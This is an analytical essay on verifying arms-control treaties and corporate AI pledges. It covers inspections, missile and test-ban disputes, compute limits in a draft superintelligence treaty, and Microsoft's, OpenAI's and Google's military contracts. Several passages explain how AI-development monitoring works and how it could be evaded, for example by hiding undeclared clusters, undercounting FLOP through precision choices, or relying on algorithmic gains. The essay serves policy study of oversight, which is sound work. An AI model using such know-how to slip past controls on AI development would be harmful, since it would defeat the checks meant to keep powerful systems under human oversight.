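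Coe and Vaynman's most striking case is Iraq after the Gulf War. By 1996 Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended, but it still obstructed inspectors. Most of the obstruction happened at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the Special Security Office, which was responsible for both hiding the weapons programmes and protecting Saddam. The United States was then trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had placed people in the inspection teams. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons. However, refusing access is evidence of a breach only if guilty states refuse more often than innocent ones, and even an innocent Iraq had strong reasons to refuse.

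Coe and Vaynman argue, contrary to other scholars, that an inspection could have proved that Iraq had nothing. They point out that the Iraq Survey Group searched the country thoroughly and at modest cost after the 2003 invasion. However, Iraq's government had already fallen, so the group had more access than any government would grant.

Britain had similar worries between the world wars. The great powers agreed to limit their large warships without inspections, because spies and newspapers could hardly miss a battleship under construction. Limits on armies and air forces would have needed inspectors. The Admiralty feared that inspectors would see how depleted Britain's stocks of war material were, and that France would then stop believing British promises to defend it.

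Negotiators can sometimes design an inspection that reveals less. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections for a treaty on intermediate-range missiles, then realized that it couldn't accept them at its own sites. The treaty it signed with the Soviet Union in 1987 had narrower inspections. At one factory, a sensor showed whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors under the same treaty measured neutrons from warheads to distinguish two Soviet missiles that looked identical from outside, the banned SS-20 and the permitted SS-25.

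Inspections can also expose company secrets that have nothing to do with a breach. An inspector who reads every contract to look for arms sales will see prices, customers and unreleased products. Coe and Vaynman suggest that a third party could look at everything and report only whether the company has complied, provided that both sides trust it to be impartial and discreet.

### Telling military and civilian versions apart

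Inspectors need less access when the military version of a technology looks different from the civilian one, because an observer can often tell from a distance whether a state has built it. If the two look alike, someone has to go inside. Letting inspectors in is riskier when the technology is widely used. A uranium enrichment plant has few connections with the rest of a country's economy and armed forces, but an inspector in a drone factory might learn about dozens of other products.

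| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since the 1970s: limits that satellites could check | Battleships between the wars: limits that spies and newspapers could check |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Uranium and plutonium: limits with intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons, and satellites since the 1970s: almost no limits |

Limits on a technology can become easier to verify as the technology changes. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union tried to freeze their numbers of long-range missiles. The Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch sites as the military, so the Americans wanted inspections, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the Soviet military was putting its missiles in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still took off from well-known launch pads. The Americans dropped their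 demand for inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits in SALT I.

Coe and Vaynman credit SALT I to better satellites. Another explanation is that military missiles had become easier to distinguish from space rockets. Both changes probably helped, but a 1971 American intelligence estimate supports the second explanation. It distinguished missiles from space rockets by their design and launch facilities, which differed more than they had ten years earlier.

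By contrast, the purpose of satellites became harder to verify. In the 1960s American analysts could usually work out what a Soviet satellite was for, and the 1967 Outer Space Treaty banned nuclear weapons in orbit without providing for inspections. In the 1970s both countries turned to space stations, which made rendezvous and docking much more common, and a craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. Talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed three times between 1978 and 1989. During the first round the Soviets wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Americans said they would never use it as a weapon, but they couldn't think of a way to prove it. Bad relations between the superpowers don't fully explain the failure, because they signed the SALT II missile treaty in mid-1979, while the satellite talks were making no progress.

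AI models are as hard to sort as those spacecraft, and they have more uses. The same model can summarize medical records for a hospital and intercepted messages for an army, and the two copies look the same.

### What can be checked in AI development

The equipment used to make AI models is easier to observe than the models. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) study three things that one government might want to confirm about another: where its AI chips are, whether known data centres are carrying out a training run above an agreed size, and whether a model's test results are genuine.

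Chips are the easiest thing for outsiders to observe. Inspectors could count them in each data centre, install cameras and return later to check whether any were missing. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory than search for secret data centres, because few firms can make the chips and developers are learning to spread one training run over many smaller sites.

It is harder to tell what the chips are doing. A data centre could keep a register of its computing jobs, and verifiers would check it by rerunning some of the jobs on machines that both sides trust. The data centre would then have to show that the chip-hours left unaccounted for were too few for a forbidden training run. Power readings alone probably couldn't expose a state trying to cheat.

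Scher and Thiergart find it more promising to limit the connections between chips. A group of 128 chips could have fast links to one another but only a slow link to the outside world. The slow link would be fast enough to send text answers to users, but too slow for the group to take part efficiently in a large training run across many sites. Inspectors would need physical access to the data centre but wouldn't need to see any of its code.

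*Verifying International Agreements on AI* also separates declared from undeclared computing, as the nuclear inspectors do, and describes six layers of checks. Three use hardware (security features inside the chips, taps on the cables between them, and sensors such as power meters), and three rely on people (whistleblowers, staff interviews and intelligence agencies). All six are meant for projects that use thousands of advanced chips for months, so a small team could go unnoticed.

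The layers are supposed to be largely independent, so the formula for repeated checks gives a rough estimate of their combined chance of finding a breach. If each of the six had a 30% chance, together they would find it 88% of the time. If a government frightened its engineers so thoroughly that whistleblowers, interviews and informants all succeeded or failed together, those three layers would count as one, leaving four independent layers and a 76% chance.

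Most of this equipment doesn't exist yet. Scher and Thiergart expect that the vast majority of their methods will need years of research, though inspectors with enough physical access could do some of the same work by hand. According to the six-layer study, states will probably be able to get around the hardware checks until much more research is done. Interviews and whistleblower programmes could start much sooner, but how well they work depends on how many people know about a breach and how loyal they are.

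How people use a finished model is harder to check than how a developer made it. To monitor use, verifiers would have to know about every running copy. Scher and Thiergart's best suggestion is to guard a model so well that it never leaves its data centre, and then to monitor the data centre. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* gives a more hopeful assessment and lists some military limits among the rules that states could check. It argues that verifiers can run tests on the model, data and code if they know which ones a data centre used.

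Even then, the tests might not show whether the pledge had been kept. Verifiers might establish that a model had transcribed ten million phone calls, but not whether the customer was a call centre or a spy agency. Fujimoto and Benz note more broadly that arms inspectors rely on physical readings that any trained expert can repeat, while AI has no equivalent that could reveal a harmful outcome in advance. Researchers are trying to predict a model's behaviour from its inner workings, but their methods don't yet give results that all experts would accept.

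### Microsoft's two reviews

The maker of a technology may not know how its customers use it either. In 2025, Microsoft investigated the same customer twice and came to different conclusions.

The customer was Israel's Ministry of Defense, which rented computing and storage on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. After employees and journalists raised concerns about the war in Gaza, Microsoft reviewed the matter internally and hired an outside firm to find further facts. The reviewers interviewed dozens of employees and read documents. On 15 May, Microsoft (2025) announced that it had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, or that the ministry had broken the terms of service. Microsoft also said that it can't see software that customers run on their own machines, or the government cloud that other companies provide to the ministry.

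On 6 August *The Guardian* reported that an Israeli military unit was using Azure to store recordings of phone calls collected through mass surveillance of Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. Nine days later Microsoft announced a second review, led by the law firm Covington & Burling, and said its standard terms of service already prohibited this type of use.

On 25 September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, reported the results to employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*. He wrote that the investigators had found evidence supporting parts of the newspaper's account. The evidence included information about the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft shut off some of the ministry's subscriptions.

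The two reviews may not have applied the same rule. In May Microsoft said its terms prohibited uses that harm people or affect them in ways the law forbids, and it reported mainly on harm. In August and September it said they prohibited mass surveillance of civilians. Microsoft says this ban had been in place all along, and Smith wrote that the company had insisted on the principle for more than two decades. But a reviewer looking for attacks on people might not treat a large archive of phone calls as a breach.

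The investigators also knew more the second time. They still didn't open the ministry's files, because Microsoft promises its customers privacy, so they worked from the company's own financial statements, internal documents and messages. A cloud company normally knows how much storage it rents to each customer, so some of the evidence may have been in Microsoft's records in May, when nobody had a reason to look at one unit's storage in one country. *The Guardian* gave them that reason, and Smith acknowledged that some of its sources had information Microsoft couldn't access. In the earlier arithmetic, the newspaper's work counts as an independent check, but a third reading of the same company documents would not.

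Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, published in June 2026, left the findings unchanged. It announced closer review of national security contracts before Microsoft signs them and a channel for employees to report misuse of the company's technology anonymously. These measures could raise the chance of finding the next breach, but neither lets anyone look at what a customer has stored, so Microsoft still can't confirm directly that it has kept its promise not to assist mass surveillance.

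The publicity also gave the military time to act. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system* quotes a report in *The Guardian* that the unit appeared to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the first article. An inspector who arrived in September might have found the recordings gone.

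### A lawsuit for the Pentagon's contracts

Outsiders can sometimes force a promiser's customer to hand over documents. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The news site The Intercept sued for the contract records under the US Freedom of Information Act and obtained more than 400 pages. According to its article *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, the pages contain much that the official announcements left out, including plans for company staff to brief the military and take part in its exercises.

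Many of the pages were heavily redacted. In a version of OpenAI's contract from February 2026, the government blacked out all the text under the heading "System Oversight", which might have explained how the company would check what the military does with its models.

Then the parties disagreed about whether one of the documents was genuine. It described models for the Pentagon with "minimal refusal rates", meaning they would seldom turn down a request. OpenAI said this was an early draft, that it had rejected the phrase, and that the signed contract didn't contain it. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* gives reasons to doubt this. The site had asked only for final contracts, and none of the documents it received was marked as a draft. A separate page, which both sides signed on 6 February, indicates that OpenAI accepted a version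 with the same number.

The government's lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed contract, but withdrew the confirmation hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI. Some days after that, the lawyer told The Intercept that the document was not the final version. The lawyer promised to send the correct one but gave no date. The Intercept still hadn't received the final version when it published its article in September 2026.

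Outsiders have no signed text against which to check OpenAI's claim that the phrase never reached the final contract. The claim may well be true, and a Pentagon spokesman also denied that any active contract contains the phrase, but both denials come from parties to the deal. Even the full text would show only what the parties had agreed, not what the military then did with the models, which the companies themselves may not know. When Bloomberg asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the military had used his company's tools in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know.

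## Bans on a named object and limits set by a number

A promise about a physical object is easier to check than a promise about what a customer does with an AI model. A missile is the same object whoever owns it, two people who weigh it get the same result, and it leaves wreckage when someone fires it. Limits on a measurable feature, such as weight or range, are easier to check for similar reasons. These promises still fail when people disagree about which objects they cover, or when outsiders cannot take the measurement.

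### "No gas" and "some gas"

Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied bargaining between enemies, gave the best-known argument for ruling out a whole category of weapon. Armies used poison gas heavily in the First World War, but the European powers kept it off the battlefield in the Second. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980) explains why they settled on no gas at all, even though a partial limit might have suited them better.

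Schelling starts from the premise that countries at war can rarely negotiate, so each has to guess which limits the other would accept. They can only settle on a limit that stands out to both of them. "Some gas" could mean many things, such as gas only against soldiers, only for the side defending itself, or only after a warning. Several of these rules might have been fairer than a total ban, but neither side had any reason to expect the other to pick the same one. If they guessed wrong, they might not find another rule in time. A rule of "no gas" doesn't have to specify how much, where or when, so both sides could arrive at it separately. Schelling concluded that unspoken limits have to rest on a difference of kind, not of degree.

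Schelling applied the same reasoning to nuclear weapons. In an extract from his *Arms and Influence*, quoted in Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026), he imagined trying to agree on a permitted number: "Ten nuclears? Why not eleven or twenty or a hundred?"

Schelling's first premise doesn't hold for people who write a pledge, because they can spell out "some gas" in as many clauses as they like instead of relying on guesswork. His argument still has some force for outsiders, who usually can't ask the promiser what a clause means and have to arrive at the same reading on their own.

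A total ban is only as clear as the term it uses for the banned object. American forces used tear gas in Vietnam, and their government maintained that the 1925 Geneva Protocol against poison gas didn't cover it. Many other governments disagreed. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 dealt with the problem by naming riot control agents, such as tear gas, separately. It bans soldiers from using them as a method of warfare but allows police to use them.

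People can also weaken a line that everyone understands. In his Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years* (2005), Schelling recalled that John Foster Dulles, the US Secretary of State in the 1950s, called the line between nuclear and other weapons a "false distinction" and wanted to get rid of it. Schelling warned that someone like Dulles might cross such a line when it hardly mattered, to make it easier to cross later. Critics of nuclear weapons rejected even nuclear explosions for digging canals and harbours, because these would get people used to the idea of nuclear explosions. By the same logic, a company that adds a sensible exception to a "no weapons" pledge changes it to "some weapons", and readers have to learn where the exception ends.

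### The range of a cruise missile

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km, whether or not they carried nuclear warheads. The United States and the Soviet Union had to negotiate the 500 km limit, which Schelling would not have expected two enemies to arrive at by guessing.

The treaty, which the Federation of American Scientists has published online, also defines how to measure range. A new ballistic missile's range is the longest distance it has flown in a test. A cruise missile, which flies like an unmanned aircraft, has its range measured as the distance it could fly before running out of fuel, so a state can't make a long-range cruise missile legal by flying it only short distances. If one missile of a type has a banned range, the ban covers every missile of that type.

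The treaty did not limit missiles for ships and aircraft. It let both countries test them from land if the launcher was fixed in place, was used only for tests, and looked different from launchers for ground-based missiles.

American officials accused Russia of using this exemption to hide a banned missile, the 9M729. Daniel Coats, then the US Director of National Intelligence, made the case in *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation* (2018). By his account, Russia first flew the missile well over 500 km from a fixed launcher, then flew it less than 500 km from a mobile one. To an observer, the first flight could look like a legal test of a naval missile, and the second like a legal test of a short-range ground missile. Together they gave Russia a mobile missile with a banned range. The Diplomat's *US Intelligence Chief Clarifies the Nature of Russia's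 INF Treaty Violation* (2018) explained that the short flights didn't make the mobile version legal, because the same missile had already flown farther.

Russia denied that the 9M729 could fly 500 km, but it didn't dispute what "500 km" meant. Coats complained that Russia wouldn't answer questions about the flights from the fixed launcher. In January 2019 Russian officers displayed the missile's container and launcher. Janes reported that they argued the 9M729 had the same engine and fuel load as an older, legal missile, the 9M728, but a heavier warhead. They also said that it came from the factory in a sealed container, so crews couldn't refuel it. According to TASS, they gave its maximum range as 480 km, 10 km less than the older missile's.

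*Moscow shows the 9M729 missile* (2019), an independent analysis, noted that the officers' cutaway diagram showed a nearly identical fuel tank and engine. But a diagram can't prove what is inside a container. To apply the treaty's measuring rule, an inspector would have had to measure the tank and the engine's fuel consumption, or watch a missile fly until it ran out of fuel, and the treaty's inspections had ended in 2001.

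Outsiders couldn't check the American evidence either, because the United States kept much of it secret to protect its sources. *Russia Declared In Violation Of INF Treaty*, a 2014 FAS analysis, suggested that widely differing estimates of the missile's range might explain why the Americans took six years to reach a finding. The two governments were still contradicting each other when the United States left the treaty in 2019.

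Stronger public evidence appeared in 2025. Reuters' *Russia uses missile in Ukraine that led Trump to quit nuclear treaty* (2025) cites a senior Ukrainian official who said that Russia had fired the 9M729 at Ukraine 23 times since August, and a military source who said that one had flown more than 1,200 km. Reuters also saw pictures of fragments marked "9M729" from a village more than 600 km from Russian territory. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control scholar, thought the parts matched what he would expect of the missile. The 1,200 km figure comes from one side in a war, and Russia could have changed the missile since 2019. Still, people outside both governments can examine the wreckage, although it appeared six years after the treaty ended.

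### Five tests for a cluster munition

Counting and weighing require less access than measuring a missile's range. A cluster munition is a bomb, shell or rocket that scatters smaller explosives, called submunitions, over a wide area. Some fail to explode at first, then kill people years later. The governments that set out to ban these weapons in 2008 first aimed at those that "cause unacceptable harm to civilians", according to a declaration quoted in a United Nations record of the talks. Readers could easily disagree about what harm is unacceptable.

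The Convention on Cluster Munitions, adopted that May, relies on tests instead. Its definition, in the copy on the Parliament of Australia's website, covers conventional weapons that release explosive submunitions weighing less than 20 kg each. A weapon with such submunitions is exempt if it has all five features below. The convention separately exempts weapons designed for smoke, flares, electronic effects or air defence.

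| Feature | How an inspector could check it |
|---|---|
| Fewer than ten explosive submunitions | Open the casing and count them |
| Each weighs more than 4 kg | Put them on a scale |
| Each is designed to detect and engage a single target object | Study the sensor and design documents, or watch a test firing |
| Each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism | Take the fuse apart |
| Each has an electronic self-deactivating feature | Examine the circuit and its power supply |

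A weapon must meet every condition on the list to escape the ban, so one with nine heavy, target-seeking submunitions but no self-deactivating feature is banned. A weapon with ten submunitions is also banned, however reliable they are. BONUS, a French-Swedish artillery shell that releases two submunitions with their own sensors, meets every condition.

The treaty's wording leaves some room for argument. It exempts a weapon that has the five features "in order to avoid indiscriminate area effects" and the danger of unexploded submunitions. A strict reader could treat this purpose as a sixth test and object to a weapon that had all five features but still left many duds. The Canadian law that implements the treaty, published by the Department of Justice Canada, omits the purpose, so only the features matter in Canada. The limit of fewer than ten submunitions also applies to what a weapon is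 "designed to contain" under the Canadian law, but to what it actually contains under the treaty. A shell with room for twelve but only nine inside might therefore meet the treaty's limit and fail Canada's.

The five features are also a proxy for the harm the negotiators cared about. A maximum failure rate would have been closer to that harm, but the rate depends on who measures it and where. Israel's M85 submunition was supposed to fail less than 1% of the time. After the 2006 war in Lebanon, people who studied the remains there estimated that about a tenth had failed. Soft ground, old fuses and a bad angle of impact can raise the number of duds, but they don't change how many submunitions a shell contains or what each one weighs.

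The convention has no inspectorate, so outsiders depend on states' own reports and the remains of used weapons. A state could make and store a banned shell without being noticed.

### Nuclear explosions and zero yield

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion" but does not define an explosion or list the tests it covers. Weapons laboratories carry out experiments that release very little nuclear energy, and the nuclear powers at first wanted to exempt some of these. The United States favoured a limit equivalent to about two kilograms of TNT, while Russia and France wanted limits measured in tonnes. They settled on zero, which fits Thomas Schelling's argument that negotiators tend to converge on conspicuous points.

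An advisory group to the treaty's organization, in a statement that the CTBTO (2019) published, says that all signatory states share this "zero-yield" reading. Zero can't be literal, because plutonium releases a little nuclear energy even when nobody touches it. In practice the United States draws the line at a chain reaction that sustains itself. If each splitting atom causes *k* more atoms to split on average, and *k* is below 1, the reaction dies out after a total of

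1 / (1 − *k*)

splits for each one that started it. With *k* at 0.9, that is ten. Above 1, the number grows until the material blows itself apart. American laboratories compress plutonium with ordinary explosives while keeping *k* below 1, and their government regards these "subcritical" experiments as legal. This is a difference of kind, but it isn't written into the treaty.

Outsiders can't tell from a distance whether a country has crossed that line. The treaty organization, the CTBTO, runs a worldwide network of sensors, many of which detect ground vibrations. *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO* (6 February 2026) puts the smallest explosion the network can reliably detect at about 500 tonnes of TNT, roughly 3% of the Hiroshima bomb. A forbidden experiment with the force of two kilograms of TNT would be 250,000 times smaller.

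The gap became a diplomatic problem in February 2026, when the United States accused China of a secret test on 22 June 2020. An American official put the event's magnitude at about 2.75, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*. China denied that it had tested a weapon. Al Arabiya's *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* (2026) reported that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded the event. In a second statement, on 17 February, Floyd confirmed that the network had picked up two very small events 12 seconds apart, but they were too weak for anyone to identify their cause from these data. An expert who spoke to NPR (2026) also thought nobody could confirm or rule out a test.

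The coordinates Floyd gave are nearly 60 km apart. *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026), from the Japan Institute of International Affairs, places them well over 100 km from China's Lop Nur test site. That distance makes a test there look less likely, though locations for such faint events are imprecise.

The United States explains the weak signal by saying that China muffled the blast, for instance by setting it off in a large underground cavity so that less energy reached the rock. This is hard to disprove, since a muffled test and a minor earthquake would both produce a faint signal. On 30 September 2026, the US National Nuclear Security Administration set off chemical explosives underground to improve its ability to detect small tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment* (2026). Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By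 Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, connects the experiment to the accusation against China.

Inspectors on the ground could look for radioactive gas and signs of digging, but members can request an inspection only once the treaty is in force. By September 2026, 179 states had ratified it, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported in *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026). Several states with nuclear technology, including the United States and China, must still ratify it before it takes effect. In November, about 250 experts from more than 60 countries took part in an inspection exercise in Namibia, according to Kommersant's *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям* (2026). Even with the treaty in force, a single inspection area may be no more than 50 km across, too small to contain both of the points that Floyd gave.

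### Superintelligence and training computation

People who want to stop the development of dangerous AI also have to choose between banning a named thing and setting a numerical limit. In late 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. The wording is as absolute as "no gas", but nobody has an example of superintelligence to compare a new system with. A model that outperforms every mathematician but can't run a small shop for a month might or might not qualify.

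*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would put such a prohibition into practice. It defines superintelligence as AI capable enough to "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". An inspector couldn't safely test for that, so the draft relies on numerical limits and treats any unauthorized development that exceeds them as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer intended.

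The limits on training are measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps a computer performs. The limit on hardware is measured in units of the H100, an AI chip made by Nvidia.

| Activity | Limit | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model | 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of a finished model, including one that predates the treaty | 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited |
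| Any training run | 10^22 FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must approve the run in advance and may monitor it |
| Grouping or linking AI chips | Computing power or memory of 16 H100s | The chips must be in a declared facility open to inspection |

These limits are strict. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded 10^24 FLOP. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would own enough chips to be affected.

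The limit on chips helps to enforce the limit on training. At full speed, 16 H100s perform about 1.58 × 10^16 operations a second.

10^22 / (1.58 × 10^16) ≈ 630,000 seconds, or about a week

10^24 / (1.58 × 10^16) ≈ 63 million seconds, or about two years

Someone with an undeclared cluster of legal size could therefore exceed the reporting limit in a week, but would need two years to reach the prohibited level. Real training is slower than this, so it would take even longer.

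At a declared facility, an inspector would count the chips, identify their models, and find out how they are connected and how long they have been running. Multiplying the number of chips by their speed and running time gives the most operations the facility could have performed. If that total is over the limit, the inspector needs more intrusive methods to find out what the chips were doing. Before starting a training run above 10^22 FLOP, the developer would also have to hand over the code, the data and an estimate of the total operations.

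### A number needs a measuring method

Scher and colleagues argue that numerical caps prevent disputes over the meaning of words. They cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. The limit still led to a long dispute. According to a post listed in Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?*, the treaty was stuck in the Senate during the Reagan administration amid arguments over Soviet cheating.

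Part of the difficulty was that American monitors couldn't measure the yield of a Soviet test directly. They measured the shaking and calculated the yield from it, and the rock under the main Soviet test site transmitted vibrations better than the rock in Nevada. Suppose, in round figures, that a tenfold increase in yield raises the magnitude by 0.8, and that the same explosion reads 0.4 higher at the Soviet site. An analyst who used the Nevada formula would overestimate the Soviet yield by a factor of

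10^(0.4 / 0.8) ≈ 3.2

A legal test of 150 kilotons would then look like one of about 470 kilotons. In 1988 scientists from each country measured an explosion at the other's test site. Two years later the governments added detailed measuring procedures to the treaty, and the Senate approved it.

A limit on FLOP needs similar rules, because chips can do arithmetic at different levels of precision. If two 8-bit operations count as one 16-bit operation, a developer that uses 1.5 × 10^24 8-bit operations could report 0.75 × 10^24, which is under the limit. The draft prevents this by counting the actual operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so the run would be illegal.

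The draft defines a training run as any process that optimizes a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It doesn't make clear whether ten successive runs on the same model count as one, or whether the total includes the computing that an older model uses to write training data for a new one. Two honest inspectors with the same records could therefore reach different totals. The tenfold growth rule in virus research also depends on what a laboratory measures as growth.

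### How better algorithms erode the limit

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it, so computation serves as a substitute that inspectors can count. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that confirming a model was trained with fewer than a set number of operations doesn't show that the limit makes anyone safer.

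A substitute can also lose its value over time. A missile that flew 600 km in 2019 reached no farther than one that flew 600 km in 1987, but developers keep getting more out of the same amount of computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of capability fall threefold each year. After *t* years, a limit that kept capability constant would have to be

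10^24 / 3^*t*

| Years after signing | Limit needed to keep capability constant | A run of 10^24 FLOP is worth, in computation at signing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 10^24 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 3 × 10^24 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 9 × 10^24 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^22 | 8.1 × 10^25 |

If the trend continued, a run of 10^22 FLOP would match the original prohibited level after about four years and two months, and developers could then train such a model without telling an inspector. The limit on chips would weaken at the same rate. After two and a half years, a single H100 could do the work that had required 16.

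Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary computation by a factor of about seven, which would take nearly two years at the average rate of improvement.

The draft has two ways to keep better algorithms from eroding its limits. The head of its technical body could lower the limits at once if there were a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both the United States and China agreed to keep it. The draft also restricts research into better algorithms. Inspectors can't count ideas as they count chips, so they would rely more on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. For approved training runs, they could also compare the developer's code with a list of permitted techniques. Outside those runs, people would still have to agree on which research "materially" advances toward superintelligence.

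## Bans defined by purpose

Numerical limits don't help much with dual-use technologies, which have both beneficial and deadly uses. Waterworks disinfect drinking water with chlorine, and armies released it as a poison gas in the First World War. A pledge never to make chlorine would keep it from waterworks, but a pledge that left it out would permit one of the easiest chemical weapons to obtain. Drafters tend to add a purpose clause, which would ban chlorine only for people who intend to hurt someone with it.

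When a pledge bans building something for a particular purpose, outsiders can't observe that purpose directly. The maker and the buyer may have different purposes, either may change their mind after the sale, and both may lie. Outsiders can only infer what they intend from evidence such as the amount sold or the customer's name.

### What Google ruled out in 2018

In its 2018 AI principles, Google promised not to "design or deploy" AI in four areas. One was weapons and other technologies "whose principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or directly facilitate injury. Another was technology that gathers or uses information "for surveillance violating internationally accepted norms".

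To show a breach of the weapons clause, an outsider would first have to settle what *implementation* means. If it means how customers use the technology, the outsider needs usage records and has to work out which use is the principal one. Suppose an army uses a video analysis system each month for 700 hours of mapping and 300 hours of finding people to shoot. Mapping is the principal use by hours, but the army may have bought the system to find targets. If *implementation* means how engineers built the system, the outsider needs design documents. Google or its customer holds all these records. The outsider would also have to argue that the system facilitates injury "directly", even when an officer looks at its output before anyone fires.

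The surveillance clause doesn't contain the word "principal", so one forbidden use would be enough to break it. But an outsider would have to find out whose data the customer collected and on what authority, then show that this violated an internationally accepted norm. Google named no treaty or court. A privacy campaigner could cite the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which prohibits "arbitrary or unlawful" interference with privacy, and a government could reply that nearly every state spies on foreigners. Two readers with complete records could still disagree, so this clause is probably the harder of the two to judge.

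Elsewhere in the principles, Google listed factors it would consider when evaluating likely uses: the technology's primary purpose and how closely it was related or adaptable to a harmful use, whether it was unique or widely available, the scale of its impact, and whether Google was supplying a general-purpose tool or a custom one. Outsiders can check some of these, such as whether competitors sell the same thing, and a contract notice may reveal custom work. But Google attached no numbers to the factors and didn't explain how much each one counted.

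The clauses give different results for three kinds of military work.

| Product | Weapons clause | Surveillance clause |
|---|---|---|
| Drone video analysis | Depends on the customer's main use, and on whether finding a person "directly" facilitates an attack | Depends on whom the drone films and which norm applies |
| General cloud contract with a defence ministry | Very hard to breach, because a cloud service has no principal purpose | A breach is possible, but only the ministry may know about it |
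| Target selection software | Close to a clear breach, if Google designs or deploys it | A breach is possible if the software draws on mass surveillance |

### Project Maven and drone video

Google wrote the principles in response to the controversy over Project Maven. In that project, the Pentagon used AI to analyse drone surveillance footage as part of its targeting work, according to *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026). Thousands of employees signed a petition against Google's involvement, and several resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract before it published the principles, so it never had to decide whether their wording ruled out Maven.

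The project would have been a hard test of the ban. A defender could have argued that the software only labelled objects in a video, and that a mountain rescue team would want the same labels. Google had expressly left open military work on search and rescue. A critic could have replied that when an analyst is looking for someone to strike, the label is a step in the attack. The two could agree on the facts about the software and still disagree about how many steps can separate a label from a death before the software no longer facilitates the death "directly".

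Six years later a similar case did arise under the principles. The Washington Post's *Google helped Israeli military contractor with AI, whistleblower alleges* (2026) describes a complaint that a former Google employee filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. According to internal documents in the complaint, someone with an Israel Defense Forces email address asked Google's cloud division in July 2024 for help getting the Gemini model to identify drones, armoured vehicles and soldiers more reliably in aerial footage. The requester's name matched that of an employee of CloudEx, an Israeli technology firm that the whistleblower described as a military contractor. Google's staff made suggestions and ran internal tests, and the customer later wrote that the problem had resolved itself.

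Google confirmed that it had answered the request but denied a breach. A spokesperson called the reply standard help-desk information and said the account spent less than "a couple hundred dollars" a month on AI products, too little for any "meaningful" use. The newspaper noted that one of Google's video services tracks objects free for the first 1,000 minutes and then charges 15 cents a minute. At that price, $200 a month would buy

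1,000 + 200 / 0.15 ≈ 2,333 minutes, or about 39 hours of footage

This is only a rough guide, because the request was about Gemini, not that service. Thirty-nine hours a month is very little for an army, but it would be enough to find out whether the system worked.

Neither clause sets a minimum amount of use. Google could point out that "scale" was among its factors for evaluating likely uses, but its list of things it would not do made no exception for small-scale use. But the whistleblower's complaint links the footage to operations in Gaza without specific evidence, and an engineer who tests software on pictures of soldiers hasn't necessarily used it to injure anyone. The whistleblower argued that Google had misled investors by repeating the principles in federal filings. The Commission declined to comment, and a complaint doesn't automatically lead to an investigation, so there may never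 be a ruling on what the clauses meant.

### Project Nimbus and the general cloud contract

In 2021 Google and Amazon won Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to provide cloud services to Israel's government. The Intercept's *Google Worried It Couldn’t Control How Israel Uses Project Nimbus, Files Reveal* (2025) draws on a confidential report that Google prepared three months before winning the contract. Google's staff expected to have "very limited visibility" into how Israel would use the software. They also wrote that the company could not restrict which services and information the government, including the defence ministry and the security service, moved to the cloud.

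Google hired a consultancy, Business for Social Responsibility, to examine the deal, and the consultancy recommended withholding machine learning and AI tools from the Israeli military. The Intercept reported in 2022 that Google made its full range of cloud AI tools available to Israeli state customers, including the defence ministry.

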